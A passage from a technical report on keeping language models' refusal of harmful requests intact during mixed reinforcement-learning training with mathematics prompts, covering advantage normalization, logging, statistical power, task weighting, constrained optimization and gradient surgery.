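If the mixed run scales advantages by a batch-wide standard deviation, researchers should repeat the run with a separate scale for each kind of prompt. In the earlier example, this raises a typical safety advantage from 0.11 to 1 and leaves a typical mathematics advantage near 1. If refusal then recovers, the shared scale was probably part of the problem. But a safety signal nine times as strong could also overcome a conflict between the two gradients, so the recovery doesn't rule one out.

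In the alternating run, each batch contains only one kind of prompt, so mathematics prompts can't affect the scale applied to safety advantages. If the shared scale caused the loss of safety, the model should keep refusing harmful requests in this run too. This run is unnecessary with group normalization, because no prompt's advantages depend on other prompts.

### What to log during training

The trainer should record the following separately for mathematics and safety prompts.

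| Measure | Pattern to look for | Likely cause | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of informative groups | Near zero for safety | Too little signal | Whether the other groups are all safe or all unsafe |
| Average absolute advantage | Much smaller for safety | Reward scales | Differences in gradient length at equal advantage |
| Share of tokens in the loss | Far below safety's share of prompts | Averaging over all tokens | Cancellation among token gradients |
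| Gradient norm before clipping | Much smaller for safety | Mathematics outweighs safety | Noise, and rescaling by Adam |
| Cosine with the other gradient | Repeatedly negative | Gradient conflict | Conflict in a few attention heads or across steps |

These patterns indicate a loss of safety only if the refusal rate on held-out requests is falling, because a model that refuses reliably also produces few informative safety groups. If the refusal rate falls while the share of informative groups rises, the safety signal has returned but is too weak or is opposed too strongly by the capability prompts. Logging the average safety reward also helps, because it distinguishes groups whose responses are all safe from groups whose responses are all unsafe.

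Comparing raw gradient norms can be misleading, because noise inflates the norm more when fewer prompts are averaged. Suppose the true safety and mathematics gradients both have length 1, and each prompt adds independent noise of length 10. The measured length is about $\sqrt{1+100/10}\approx3.3$ when averaged over 10 safety prompts and about $\sqrt{1+100/90}\approx1.5$ when averaged over 90 mathematics prompts. The safety gradient then appears more than twice as long as the mathematics gradient, although their true lengths are equal. The split-batch method that Wu and colleagues used removes this bias.

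The two gradients compared by cosine must be computed at the same weights. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* also estimated a reward-based direction for each capability at the same checkpoints of a mixed run, then averaged the cosines within each of four training stages. Averaging makes a small but persistent conflict easier to see.

### What to test afterwards

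The test set needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that look alarming, to catch over-refusal. It should also include ordinary mathematics problems, because a run that damages every ability has a broader problem than a loss of safety.

Honesty needs to be tested separately from refusal of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed a direction in models' internal activity that was associated with safety refusals. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete or unanswerable requests. A mixed run could therefore damage one kind of refusal without affecting the other.

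The best honesty questions come in pairs, such as a solvable problem and a copy with a necessary fact removed. The model passes a pair only if it solves the original and abstains on the copy, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

### How many prompts and how many runs?

Suppose two models each answer 200 harmful requests, and one refuses 95% while the other refuses 92%. If the two sets of requests are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

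$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{200}+\frac{0.92\times0.08}{200}}\approx0.025.$$

The 3-point fall is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the 5% significance level, the number of requests per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.95\times0.05+0.92\times0.08)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}050.$$

Giving both models the same requests reduces the number needed, because the models tend to fail on the same ones. If their answers were independent, the models would differ on about 12% of requests, with one refusing and the other not. If they differ on only 5% (4% where only the better model refuses and 1% where only the worse one does), about 430 requests are enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

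Sampling several answers to each request also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But 200 harmful requests in five rewordings each don't count as 1,000 independent requests. When Miller accounted for related questions in real tests, the standard error was up to three times as large.

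Adding test prompts does not reduce the randomness of training, since two runs with identical settings can end with different refusal rates. From the variation it measured between runs, *What Broke & Why* estimates that a researcher needs 16 runs per version to establish a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a similar standard deviation of 4.4 points, but from only three fine-tuning runs, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The spread can also be much smaller. *PRIOR* (2026) repeated GRPO three times from each of two starting points, and accuracy on visual questions had standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points.

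Refusal rates may vary by more or less than these scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points even with unlimited test prompts, so a 3-point fall could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real fall of that size would take about seven runs of each version. A developer who can't do that many runs for every version should repeat the mixed and alternating runs first.

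Repeats of the same run also show how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from one model, so that any difference it finds is a false alarm. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change, which matters because a study with too few prompts or runs can easily miss a real loss.

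Comparing five models in pairs on three tests gives 30 comparisons, and one or two would look significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this. It's also sensible to choose mixed versus alternating runs as the main comparison before looking at any results.

### False alarms from grading and truncation

If a grader has the same error rates on every model, it usually makes a real difference look smaller. The greater danger is that training can change how a model words its refusals, so the grader makes more errors on one model than on another. Suppose two models both refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the grader misses 1% of the first model's refusals and 4% of the second's because the second uses unfamiliar wording. The measured refusal rates are about 94% and 91%, a 3-point gap even though both models refuse equally often.

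Automatic checks make enough errors to matter. In the study by Menezes and colleagues, one flagged 6 of 218 responses as failures to refuse, but four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a clear failure. A judge model can also decline to grade, as theirs did on two of six safety questions, so evaluators should count missing scores. Someone who doesn't know which run produced which response should check a sample from every model.

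Mathematics training often makes responses longer, and a response may hit the length limit before reaching a refusal. Depending on the grader, it then counts either as a failure to refuse or as safe because it contains nothing harmful yet. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of responses, and they regenerated every response with a limit of 1,024. Truncation can also distort the training logs, because one cut-off response with a low reward makes an otherwise all-safe group look informative. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) avoids this by excluding truncated responses from the scoring, the group statistics and the loss.

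The server can also cause small changes, since the requests it processes together may affect a model's output. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) therefore examines whether safety changes more than capability under the same serving conditions. The simplest precaution when comparing training runs is to serve every model the same way.

### The closest published comparisons

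Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, come closest to testing this. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, once without general reasoning prompts and once with them in the same batch as safety prompts. The mixed version left out the gradient correction used in their full method. It resisted 97.2% of 250 jailbreak prompts, against 99.2% without the reasoning prompts, a difference of five responses, or about 1.7 standard errors if the samples were independent. On StrongREJECT the mixed version did slightly better, 98.9% against 98.3%, and on a test that also grades the safety of the model's reasoning it scored 68.7 against 61.9. They report no repeated runs and don't say whether both versions saw the same number of safety prompts. Without a run that alternated between safety and reasoning batches, even a clear loss could have come from training the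 same weights on both kinds of prompt rather than from sharing a batch.

*Safety Mid-Training* compares GRPO on 5,000 prompts, balanced between safety and general tasks, with GRPO on 5,000 general prompts. Without safety prompts, the Qwen3-4B base model ended 13.2 points less safe, but the same model with earlier training on safety reasoning ended only 1.4 points less safe. In supervised training, *Beyond Task Completion* found that removing 81 refusal examples from a mixture cut the share of attacks a computer-use agent avoided from 66.3% to 13.0%. Both experiments measure the benefit of safety data, but neither compares training on the same safety data with and without capability prompts in the batch.

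## Can changing task weights or sampling restore the balance?

If the logs show that safety prompts contribute too little to the update, a developer can multiply their rewards, multiply their advantages or loss, or sample more of them. The developer can instead set a minimum level of safety and let the algorithm find the weight needed to maintain it. The choice matters because multiplying the rewards often has no effect under GRPO.

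### Multiplying the reward, the loss or the number of prompts

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward for a safety prompt by five. The group's mean and standard deviation also grow fivefold, so group normalization returns the same advantages as before:

$$\frac{5r-5\mu_g}{5\sigma_g}=\frac{r-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

The advantages would grow fivefold without the division by $\sigma_g$, and almost as much with batch scaling. In the earlier example, where safety scores varied by 0.05 within a group, the typical safety advantage would rise from 0.11 to 0.53.

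Multiplying the loss works under any of these schemes, because it happens after normalization. In a batch of 90 mathematics prompts and 10 safety prompts, a fivefold weight raises the safety share from 10% to

$$\frac{5\times10}{5\times10+90}\approx36\%.$$

Multiplying the advantages for safety prompts by five has the same effect on the reward gradient as multiplying their loss by five. But if the loss includes a KL penalty, multiplying the loss also pulls the model's safety responses five times as hard towards the reference model. That could help if the reference model already refuses reliably.

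Changing task weights or sampling doesn't create a learning signal in a zero-variance group. If the model responds safely 99% of the time, weighting safety prompts five times as heavily raises the safety share of the informative groups from 0.9% to only 4%, and 45% of batches still contain no informative safety group. Sampling five times as many safety prompts gives the same average share but spreads it over more batches.

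| Change | Safety share by weight | Batches with no informative safety group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% |
| Rewards × 5, group normalization | 10% | 45% |
| Loss × 5 | 36% | 45% |
| Safety prompts × 5 | 36% | 2% |

The extra prompts also make the safety gradient less noisy, but the model has to answer 140 prompts per batch instead of 100.

A larger weight on safety can also overcome a gradient conflict, but mathematics then improves less. Suppose the mathematics and safety gradients both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. In units of the step size, an unweighted step changes safety by $0.1-0.9\times0.5=-0.35$. With five times the weight on safety, the change is $0.5-0.45=+0.05$, so safety improves slightly, while the gain in mathematics falls from 0.85 to 0.65.

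GEPO, a method from Cheng and colleagues, adjusts advantages according to how unpredictable the responses in each group are. It halves the positive advantages in unusually predictable groups and cuts the negative advantages in unusually unpredictable ones to a fifth. On a mixture of capability tasks, one model trained with GEPO averaged 54.2, compared with 51.5 and 51.8 for two other methods that control unpredictability. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, so GEPO might well treat groups of them as unusually predictable and halve the reinforcement for refusing on safety prompts.

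A developer who fixes a weight in advance also has to guess how much safety training the run will need. In 2018, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues introduced GradNorm for networks that learn several tasks at once. It adjusts each task's loss weight during training to keep the gradients at comparable lengths. In a mixed RL run, a rule like that could go wrong when the model already refuses reliably. The safety gradient would then be short and mostly noise, and the rule would raise its weight.

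### How Multi-Task GRPO chooses weights

Ramesh and colleagues designed Multi-Task GRPO to raise accuracy on the task where the model does worst. Such methods usually give more weight to tasks with a higher loss, but the GRPO loss doesn't indicate which task is failing. It is zero when the responses to a prompt are all wrong and also when they are all right. Even a group with both right and wrong responses has zero loss before the first update, because its advantages cancel out. They therefore use the average reward $J_k$ on each task $k$ instead.

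They add a measure of improvement, $I_k$, which is the change in the task's GRPO objective over one update. The objective starts near zero for every task, but it rises if the update made the task's better responses more likely. For a small step, the change is proportional to the inner product between the task's gradient and the step, so a task whose gradient opposes the step shows negative improvement.

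The two measures set the weights $z_k$, which are positive and add up to one:

$$s_k=I_k+cJ_k,\qquad \xi_k\leftarrow\xi_k-\eta\,z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_jz_js_j\Big),\qquad z_k=\frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_je^{\xi_j}}.$$

Here $c$ sets how much reward counts relative to improvement, and $\eta$ is the step size. A task whose score $s_k$ is below the weighted average gains weight. For example, three tasks might start with weights of a third each and have average rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If improvement is ignored and $c=\eta=1$, one step changes their weights to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

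When Ramesh and colleagues set the weights by reward alone, the weights became unstable. The worst task gained weight until it had nearly all of it, and kept it until another task became worse. Countdown, the number puzzle, got almost no weight after the early steps. The improvement term counteracts this, because a weak task that is improving quickly needs less extra weight than one that has stalled.

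The weights then determine how many prompts the batch should contain from each task. Filtering out zero-variance groups would change those proportions, so the sampler compensates by drawing extra prompts. In the three-task experiment, it drew three times as many prompts as the batch needed, with more draws for tasks that often lose groups to the filter. If a task still fell short, the sampler drew again, for up to ten rounds.

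This would take a lot of compute for safety prompts that the model nearly always handles well, because few of their groups pass the filter. On the reasoning tasks that Ramesh and colleagues used, each step was only 10% slower with the sampler than with DAPO.

One experiment compared GRPO, DAPO and Multi-Task GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks: Countdown, logic puzzles called Zebra, and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. Accuracy on the worst task was 30.3% with GRPO, 52.6% with DAPO and 58.8% with Multi-Task GRPO. The adaptive weights account for only a small part of the gain over GRPO, since worst-task accuracy was 54.6% with the sampler and fixed equal weights. With adaptive weights and no sampler, it was 41.9%, and average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.9%. In that run, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up about 45% of the batch after filtering.

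On nine tasks, made up of easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising $c$ improved performance on the worst task but lowered average accuracy.

All of these were reasoning tasks with answers a program can check. On a mixture of mathematics and safety, the same rule could move weight in the wrong direction. If the average reward is 0.4 on mathematics and 0.9 on safety, the rule counts mathematics as the worst task. One step with $c=\eta=1$ would then lower safety's weight from 10% to 9.2%, unless safety were deteriorating fast enough for the improvement term to prevent this. The rule treats the two rewards as if they were on a common scale, but solving 40% of hard mathematics problems may be excellent, while complying with 10% of harmful requests may be unacceptable.

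### Several rewards for one response

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which each response earns several rewards. Suppose a response can earn one point for a correct answer and another for the right format. If one group of two responses has totals of 0 and 1, and another has totals of 0 and 2, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, so the second group gets advantages twice as large. It then normalizes the sums over the whole batch.

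Liu and colleagues also suggest that GDPO can recover a signal when responses have equal total rewards. In their example, three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so their sum is still zero for every response.

In RL on tool use, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%, over five runs. Reward weights can be unreliable, though. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

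GDPO doesn't rebalance a batch in which mathematics prompts have one reward and safety prompts have a different one. When each prompt has only one reward, normalizing each reward separately is the same as ordinary group normalization. The final batch step divides all advantages by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratio.

GDPO also allows one reward to compensate for another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, points out that an unsafe response can get a positive total advantage if its other rewards are high enough. For example, if one response in eight is unsafe, its safety advantage is −2.65. Four other rewards with advantages of +1 each would bring its total to +1.35, and the update would make the unsafe response more likely.

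### Setting a minimum level of safety

In constrained training, the developer states the safety level directly. The algorithm maximizes the average mathematics reward $J_M$ on the condition that the average safety $J_S$ is at least $s_{\min}$. It does this by maximizing

$$J_M+\lambda\,(J_S-s_{\min})$$

while adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ after each step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda+\eta\,(s_{\min}-\hat s),\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\big),$$

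where $\hat s$ is a running estimate of safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constrained training of this kind to a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with helpfulness as the goal and harmlessness as the constraint.

Suppose the floor is 0.90 and $\eta$ is 0.5. While measured safety is 0.80, $\lambda$ rises from zero by 0.05 per step and reaches 1 after 20 steps. If safety then recovers to 0.94, $\lambda$ falls by 0.02 per step and takes 50 steps to return to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

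Because $\lambda$ accumulates past shortfalls, it reacts late and can overshoot and oscillate. The textbook describes controllers that also respond to the current shortfall and to how fast it is changing. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reduces the oscillation by using recent gradients to predict the next one in each update.

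In a mixed run, $\lambda$ acts as a loss weight on the safety prompts, so it can't produce a gradient from a zero-variance group either. But it rises when safety falls, which is usually when groups with both safe and unsafe responses reappear. However, if the shortfall comes from a few prompts on which the model is always unsafe, those prompts still provide no gradient, so $\lambda$ would keep rising and put more weight on all the other safety prompts.

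### Normalization can cancel the multiplier

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, combined constrained training with GRPO on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with a separate reward for each type. The batch contained no mathematics or code. The model was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. Han allowed harmful answers to at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals of at most 10% of harmless ones, with a multiplier for each limit.

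On a harmful request, the basic reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is a scoring model's probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ makes the total $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Group normalization then cancels the factor $1+\lambda$, as it cancelled the factor of five. In Han's runs, $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit. The rate of harmful answers on held-out requests averaged 10.2% over three runs, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without limits.

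Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the case where one response has a task reward and several costs. If the trainer adds them up before normalizing, the effective multiplier on cost $k$ is

$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined reward. Suppose half the responses succeed at the task, one in eight breaks a rule, and the two are unrelated. With $\lambda=1$ and a weight of 1 on the task reward, the effective weights are 0.83 for the task and 0.55 for the rule. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 changes them to 0.29 and 0.96. The rule now counts five times as much relative to the task, as intended, but mostly because the task reward has lost weight. The group as a whole can't count for more than before,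 so it can't outweigh groups from other prompts.

Girgis and colleagues normalize the task reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. On Han's harmful requests, this makes a typical advantage about $1+\lambda$ instead of 1. In the batch of 90 mathematics and 10 safety prompts, a multiplier of 4 would give safety the 36% share from the earlier calculation.

Han compared four ways of scaling the advantages, with one run for each setting. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on held-out requests.

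| Scaling | No limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalization of the combined reward | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Batch scaling | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| No scaling | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Separate normalization of reward and cost | 8.0 | 5.0 |

With batch scaling, a larger $\lambda$ increases the shared scale, which shrinks the advantages of the harmless requests. In a mixed batch, it would shrink the advantages of the mathematics prompts. Over three runs, the rate of harmful answers averaged 4.8% with separate normalization and 6.1% with no scaling. Refusals of 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% with plain GRPO to 4.0% with either method, but stayed at or below 2% on a wider set of 400. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests.

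Han's training prompts made the task easier than it would be in many mixed runs. Han started with 598 candidate harmful requests and kept only those for which four samples from the starting model included both harmful and harmless answers. As a result, few groups had zero variance at the start.

Separate normalization also did well outside safety training. Girgis and colleagues trained a 7B model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding short responses and setting minimum levels for correctness and format. The model answered 88.7% of problems correctly with separate normalization and 73.1% when the trainer combined the rewards before normalizing them. In a small navigation game, combining the rewards first led to the opposite error, and the agent avoided danger far more than the limit required. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate normalization for robots.

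The method changes what the multiplier means, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing a cost by its standard deviation gives rare violations more weight. That may suit safety training, but the algorithm no longer solves exactly the constrained problem the developer wrote down.

### The limit is only as good as the measurement

GRPO only needs a safety scorer to rank the responses to a prompt correctly. A constraint also needs the average score to be accurate, because the multiplier's update depends on how that average compares with the limit. If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, the multiplier settles only when the true rate is $\varepsilon-b$.

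One of Han's scorers, a 4-billion-parameter open model, estimated the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With an error that large, the measured rate could meet the 10% limit only if the true rate were −6%, so the multiplier against refusal kept rising even though the model rarely over-refused. The rising multiplier worked against the limit on harm, and the rate of harmful answers was 7.6%. The 4.8% came from correcting the scores with about 200 labelled responses per question. When Han altered another scorer's scores to understate harm, the harm constraint became inactive and the rate of harmful answers stayed at about 12%.

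A fixed weight avoids this problem but is hard to choose. With that other scorer, a single constrained run reached 7.6% harmful answers, and its $\lambda$ peaked near 2 and ended near 1.4. Training with a fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, while a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as training with no limit. With the 4-billion-parameter scorer, a fixed weight of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected constraint.

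Sampling error would also be a problem in the running example. Five harmful requests with eight rollouts each give 40 responses per batch, so an estimate of a 10% rate has a standard error of at least 5 points. *CARGO-VL* (2026), which trains models to answer or defer on questions about images, estimates its rates on a separate batch after every fourth update. Averaging over many steps also reduces the error but makes the multiplier slower to react.

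A single average pass rate can also hide a serious failure. The safety tasks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* include single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks with tools. If agent tasks made up a tenth of such a set, a model could fail half of them, pass 95% of the rest, and still meet a 90% floor. Setting a separate floor for each kind of task would catch this, but each estimate would then use even fewer prompts.

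## Does gradient surgery protect safety training?

Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes another before the optimizer takes its step. It changes nothing when the safety and mathematics gradients don't conflict, whereas a larger weight on safety prompts applies at every step. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, PCGrad, and tested it on image recognition and robot control.

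### What the projection removes

When $g_M\cdot g_S<0$, PCGrad replaces the two gradients with

$$g_M'=g_M-\frac{g_M\cdot g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}\,g_S,\qquad g_S'=g_S-\frac{g_M\cdot g_S}{\lVert g_M\rVert^2}\,g_M$$

and steps along their sum. Each new gradient is perpendicular to the other task's original one. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them alone.

A model with only two weights might have a safety gradient of (0, 1) and a mathematics gradient of (9, −3), each already multiplied by its share of the batch. Their sum is (9, −2), and a step in that direction makes safety worse. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The mathematics gradient becomes (9, 0) and the safety gradient becomes (0.3, 0.9), so the combined step is (9.3, 0.9). A developer who puts safety first can adjust only the mathematics gradient, which gives a combined step of (9, 1).

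| Gradients projected | Step | Change in safety | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, −2) | −2 | +87 |
| Both | (9.3, 0.9) | +0.9 | +81 |
| Mathematics only | (9, 1) | +1 | +78 |
| Safety only | (9.3, −2.1) | −2.1 | +90 |

The changes are first-order estimates per unit of step size. Protecting safety reduces the mathematics gain by about 7% with PCGrad and 10% with the one-sided version. Projecting only the safety gradient, as two of the methods below do, leaves safety slightly worse off than no surgery.

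Gradient surgery changes the gradients only when they oppose each other. If the mathematics gradient were (9, 0), it would be perpendicular to the safety gradient and PCGrad would change nothing, however small the safety gradient was. PCGrad also has no effect without a safety gradient to project against. In the running example with a model that responds safely 99% of the time, about 45% of batches contain no informative safety group, so PCGrad leaves the mathematics gradient unchanged on those steps.

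Averaging the gradients from all the safety prompts can also hide a conflict. Suppose harmful requests give a gradient of (0, 1), towards refusing, and harmless ones give (0, −1), towards answering. Their average is zero, so PCGrad would leave unchanged a mathematics gradient that makes the model refuse both kinds of request less often. Treating the two kinds as separate tasks fixes this, because any vertical component of the mathematics gradient then opposes one of them, and the projection removes it.

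### Small steps and true gradients

The promise that safety won't get worse is a first-order one. Suppose safety also depends on the first weight, is at its best at that weight's current value, and falls by $d^2/2$ when the weight moves by $d$. A step of size $\alpha$ along (9, 1) changes safety by

$$\alpha-\tfrac12(9\alpha)^2=\alpha-40.5\,\alpha^2,$$

which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.025. The projection removed the direct opposition but left a long sideways move, and over a long enough move the curvature wins.

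Yu and colleagues' two theorems concern the sum of two tasks' losses, so neither guarantees that safety will improve. In the first, the losses are convex and the step size is at most $1/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the summed loss can change. PCGrad then either reaches the lowest value of the sum or stops where the two gradients are exactly opposed. It stops there because each projection removes the whole gradient, whereas the one-sided version would keep improving safety. The second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as a plain step. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ in length, the curvature must be high, and the step size must be at least $2/(\ell-\xi L)$, where $\ell\le L$ is a lower bound on the curvature and $\xi$ is never negative. This minimum is at least $2/L$, twice the largest step size the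 first theorem allows, so no step size satisfies both.

Noise is probably the bigger problem in RL on language models, because the trainer projects against a safety gradient estimated from only a handful of prompts. Suppose this estimate is the true safety gradient, of length 1, plus unrelated noise of length 10. Its squared length is then about 101, and the projection removes only about $3/101\approx0.03$ of the 3 units by which the mathematics gradient opposes the true safety gradient. Ten times as many safety prompts would raise this to about 0.27. In both cases the projection removes all of the measured conflict, so gradient angles logged after surgery would not show the conflict that remains.

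Adam can undo the projection. Yu and colleagues pass the corrected gradient to the optimizer, which rescales it weight by weight. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and surgery produces (3, −2), which improves safety by 1 per unit step. If Adam divides the first weight's update by 6 and the second's by 2, the actual step is (0.5, −1), and safety falls by 0.5. Adam's running average also includes earlier corrected gradients, which the trainer projected against earlier safety gradients rather than the current one.

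With more than two tasks, the order of the projections matters. If the trainer makes the mathematics gradient perpendicular first to the safety gradient and then to the code gradient, the second correction adds back some of the code gradient, which may oppose safety. PCGrad picks the order at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that the importance of this random order is a sign that removing the conflicting part isn't always right, and notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. A developer who wants to protect safety should at least project against it last.

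### Surgery in RL on mathematics and chat

Cai and colleagues, in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tested gradient surgery in RL on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a variant of GRPO on mathematics, chat and, in some runs, instruction following. An answer checker graded the mathematics and a preference model graded the chat. No run taught refusal. But because chat has an open-ended, learned reward, mathematics plus chat is somewhat closer to mathematics plus safety than mathematics plus code would be.

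Cai and colleagues first trained Qwen on one domain after the other. Training on chat alone gave a chat score of 47.9, which fell to 41.0 after further training on mathematics. In the reverse order, chat reached only 38.3. Mathematics accuracy fell much less, from 61.3% when trained alone to 60.4% and 60.0% in the two orders. They suggest that mathematics training makes responses more uniform, so the model explores less when it moves on to chat. Training on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following left mathematics accuracy at 0.9%, which is so low that the model probably stopped formatting its answers correctly.

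In the mixed runs, mathematics made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the prompts. Accuracy on mathematics rose with its share, but even at 90% it stayed below that of the model trained on mathematics alone. The effect on chat followed no simple pattern. The paper concludes that changing the proportions isn't enough to remove interference. Matching the mathematics-only model is a demanding standard, though, and surgery doesn't meet it either. The best surgical run with Qwen, which also included instruction following, reached 60.8% on mathematics. The mixed runs also had a stronger KL penalty than the mathematics runs, which may partly explain their lower accuracy.

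During mixed training, the mathematics and chat gradients often conflicted and differed in length. The amount of conflict varied a lot between modules (the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer), so Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad to each module separately. This way, PCGrad can detect a conflict in one block even when the two domains agree in others, and it leaves the gradient unchanged in the blocks where they agree.

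The table compares plain mixing, surgery on the whole gradient, and surgery by module. Its last two columns give the average over the same 11 benchmarks after training on mathematics and chat, and after training on all three domains.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat | Average, two domains | Average, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 44.6 |
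| Qwen | Whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen | By module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama | Whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| Llama | By module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 32.6 |

With two domains, applying gradient surgery module by module beat plain mixing by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. About two-thirds of the Qwen gain comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. On Llama, math accuracy fell slightly. Compared with ordinary PCGrad, the module-by-module version raised the average by only 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama.

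The three-domain runs are harder to explain. Llama gained 5.3 points from surgery by module, but Qwen gained 0.4, and surgery on the whole gradient made Qwen worse than plain mixing. Adding instruction-following prompts to the plain mixture had raised Qwen's chat score from 38.0 to 49.3, about as much as surgery did with two domains. Either the third domain happened to remove most of the interference, or results vary considerably between runs. The comparison doesn't include the repeated runs needed to tell which explanation is right.

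When Cai and colleagues left the normalization layers out of the surgery, performance dropped sharply on both domains, even though those layers hold the fewest weights of any type they tested. This ablation deserves a follow-up, since a gradient conflict in those layers would barely show in a cosine similarity computed over the whole model.

The surgery took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, or 0.15%. A mixed batch already contains every task's rollouts, so the trainer can accumulate each task's gradient separately without computing extra ones, but it has to store them. For a 7-billion-parameter model with four bytes per weight, each additional gradient takes 28 GB of memory, or 3.5 GB per processor when the model is split across eight.

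### Protecting safety from the other data

PCGrad treats its tasks alike. Other methods project only one side, and they differ in which side they protect.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) uses gradient surgery to protect safety when a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. Training is supervised, and each step computes one gradient on the customer's data and another on trusted safety prompts. If the two conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient in full, as in the (9, 1) step.

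The safety gradient comes from a KL loss that keeps the model's output probabilities on harmful requests close to those of the original model. Unlike a GRPO reward, this loss can still give a gradient when all the sampled responses are equally safe. If the original model refuses with probability $q_0$ and the current one with probability $q$, the pull on the log-odds of refusing is proportional to $q_0-q$. This pull is zero until the model drifts, and it stays strong even when refusals have become rare. GRPO's usual KL penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, so its gradient shrinks toward zero as refusals become rare. The KL loss can only preserve the original model's refusals, so it suits a model that already refuses well.

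Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, adding 100 safety examples for the defences that use them. When a quarter of the customer's data was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests with no defence, 37.5% with the safety examples mixed in, and 4.2% with SafeGrad. Task accuracy was about half a percentage point lower with SafeGrad than with no defence. The optimizer was a variant of Adam, so Adam's rescaling apparently doesn't always ruin the protection.

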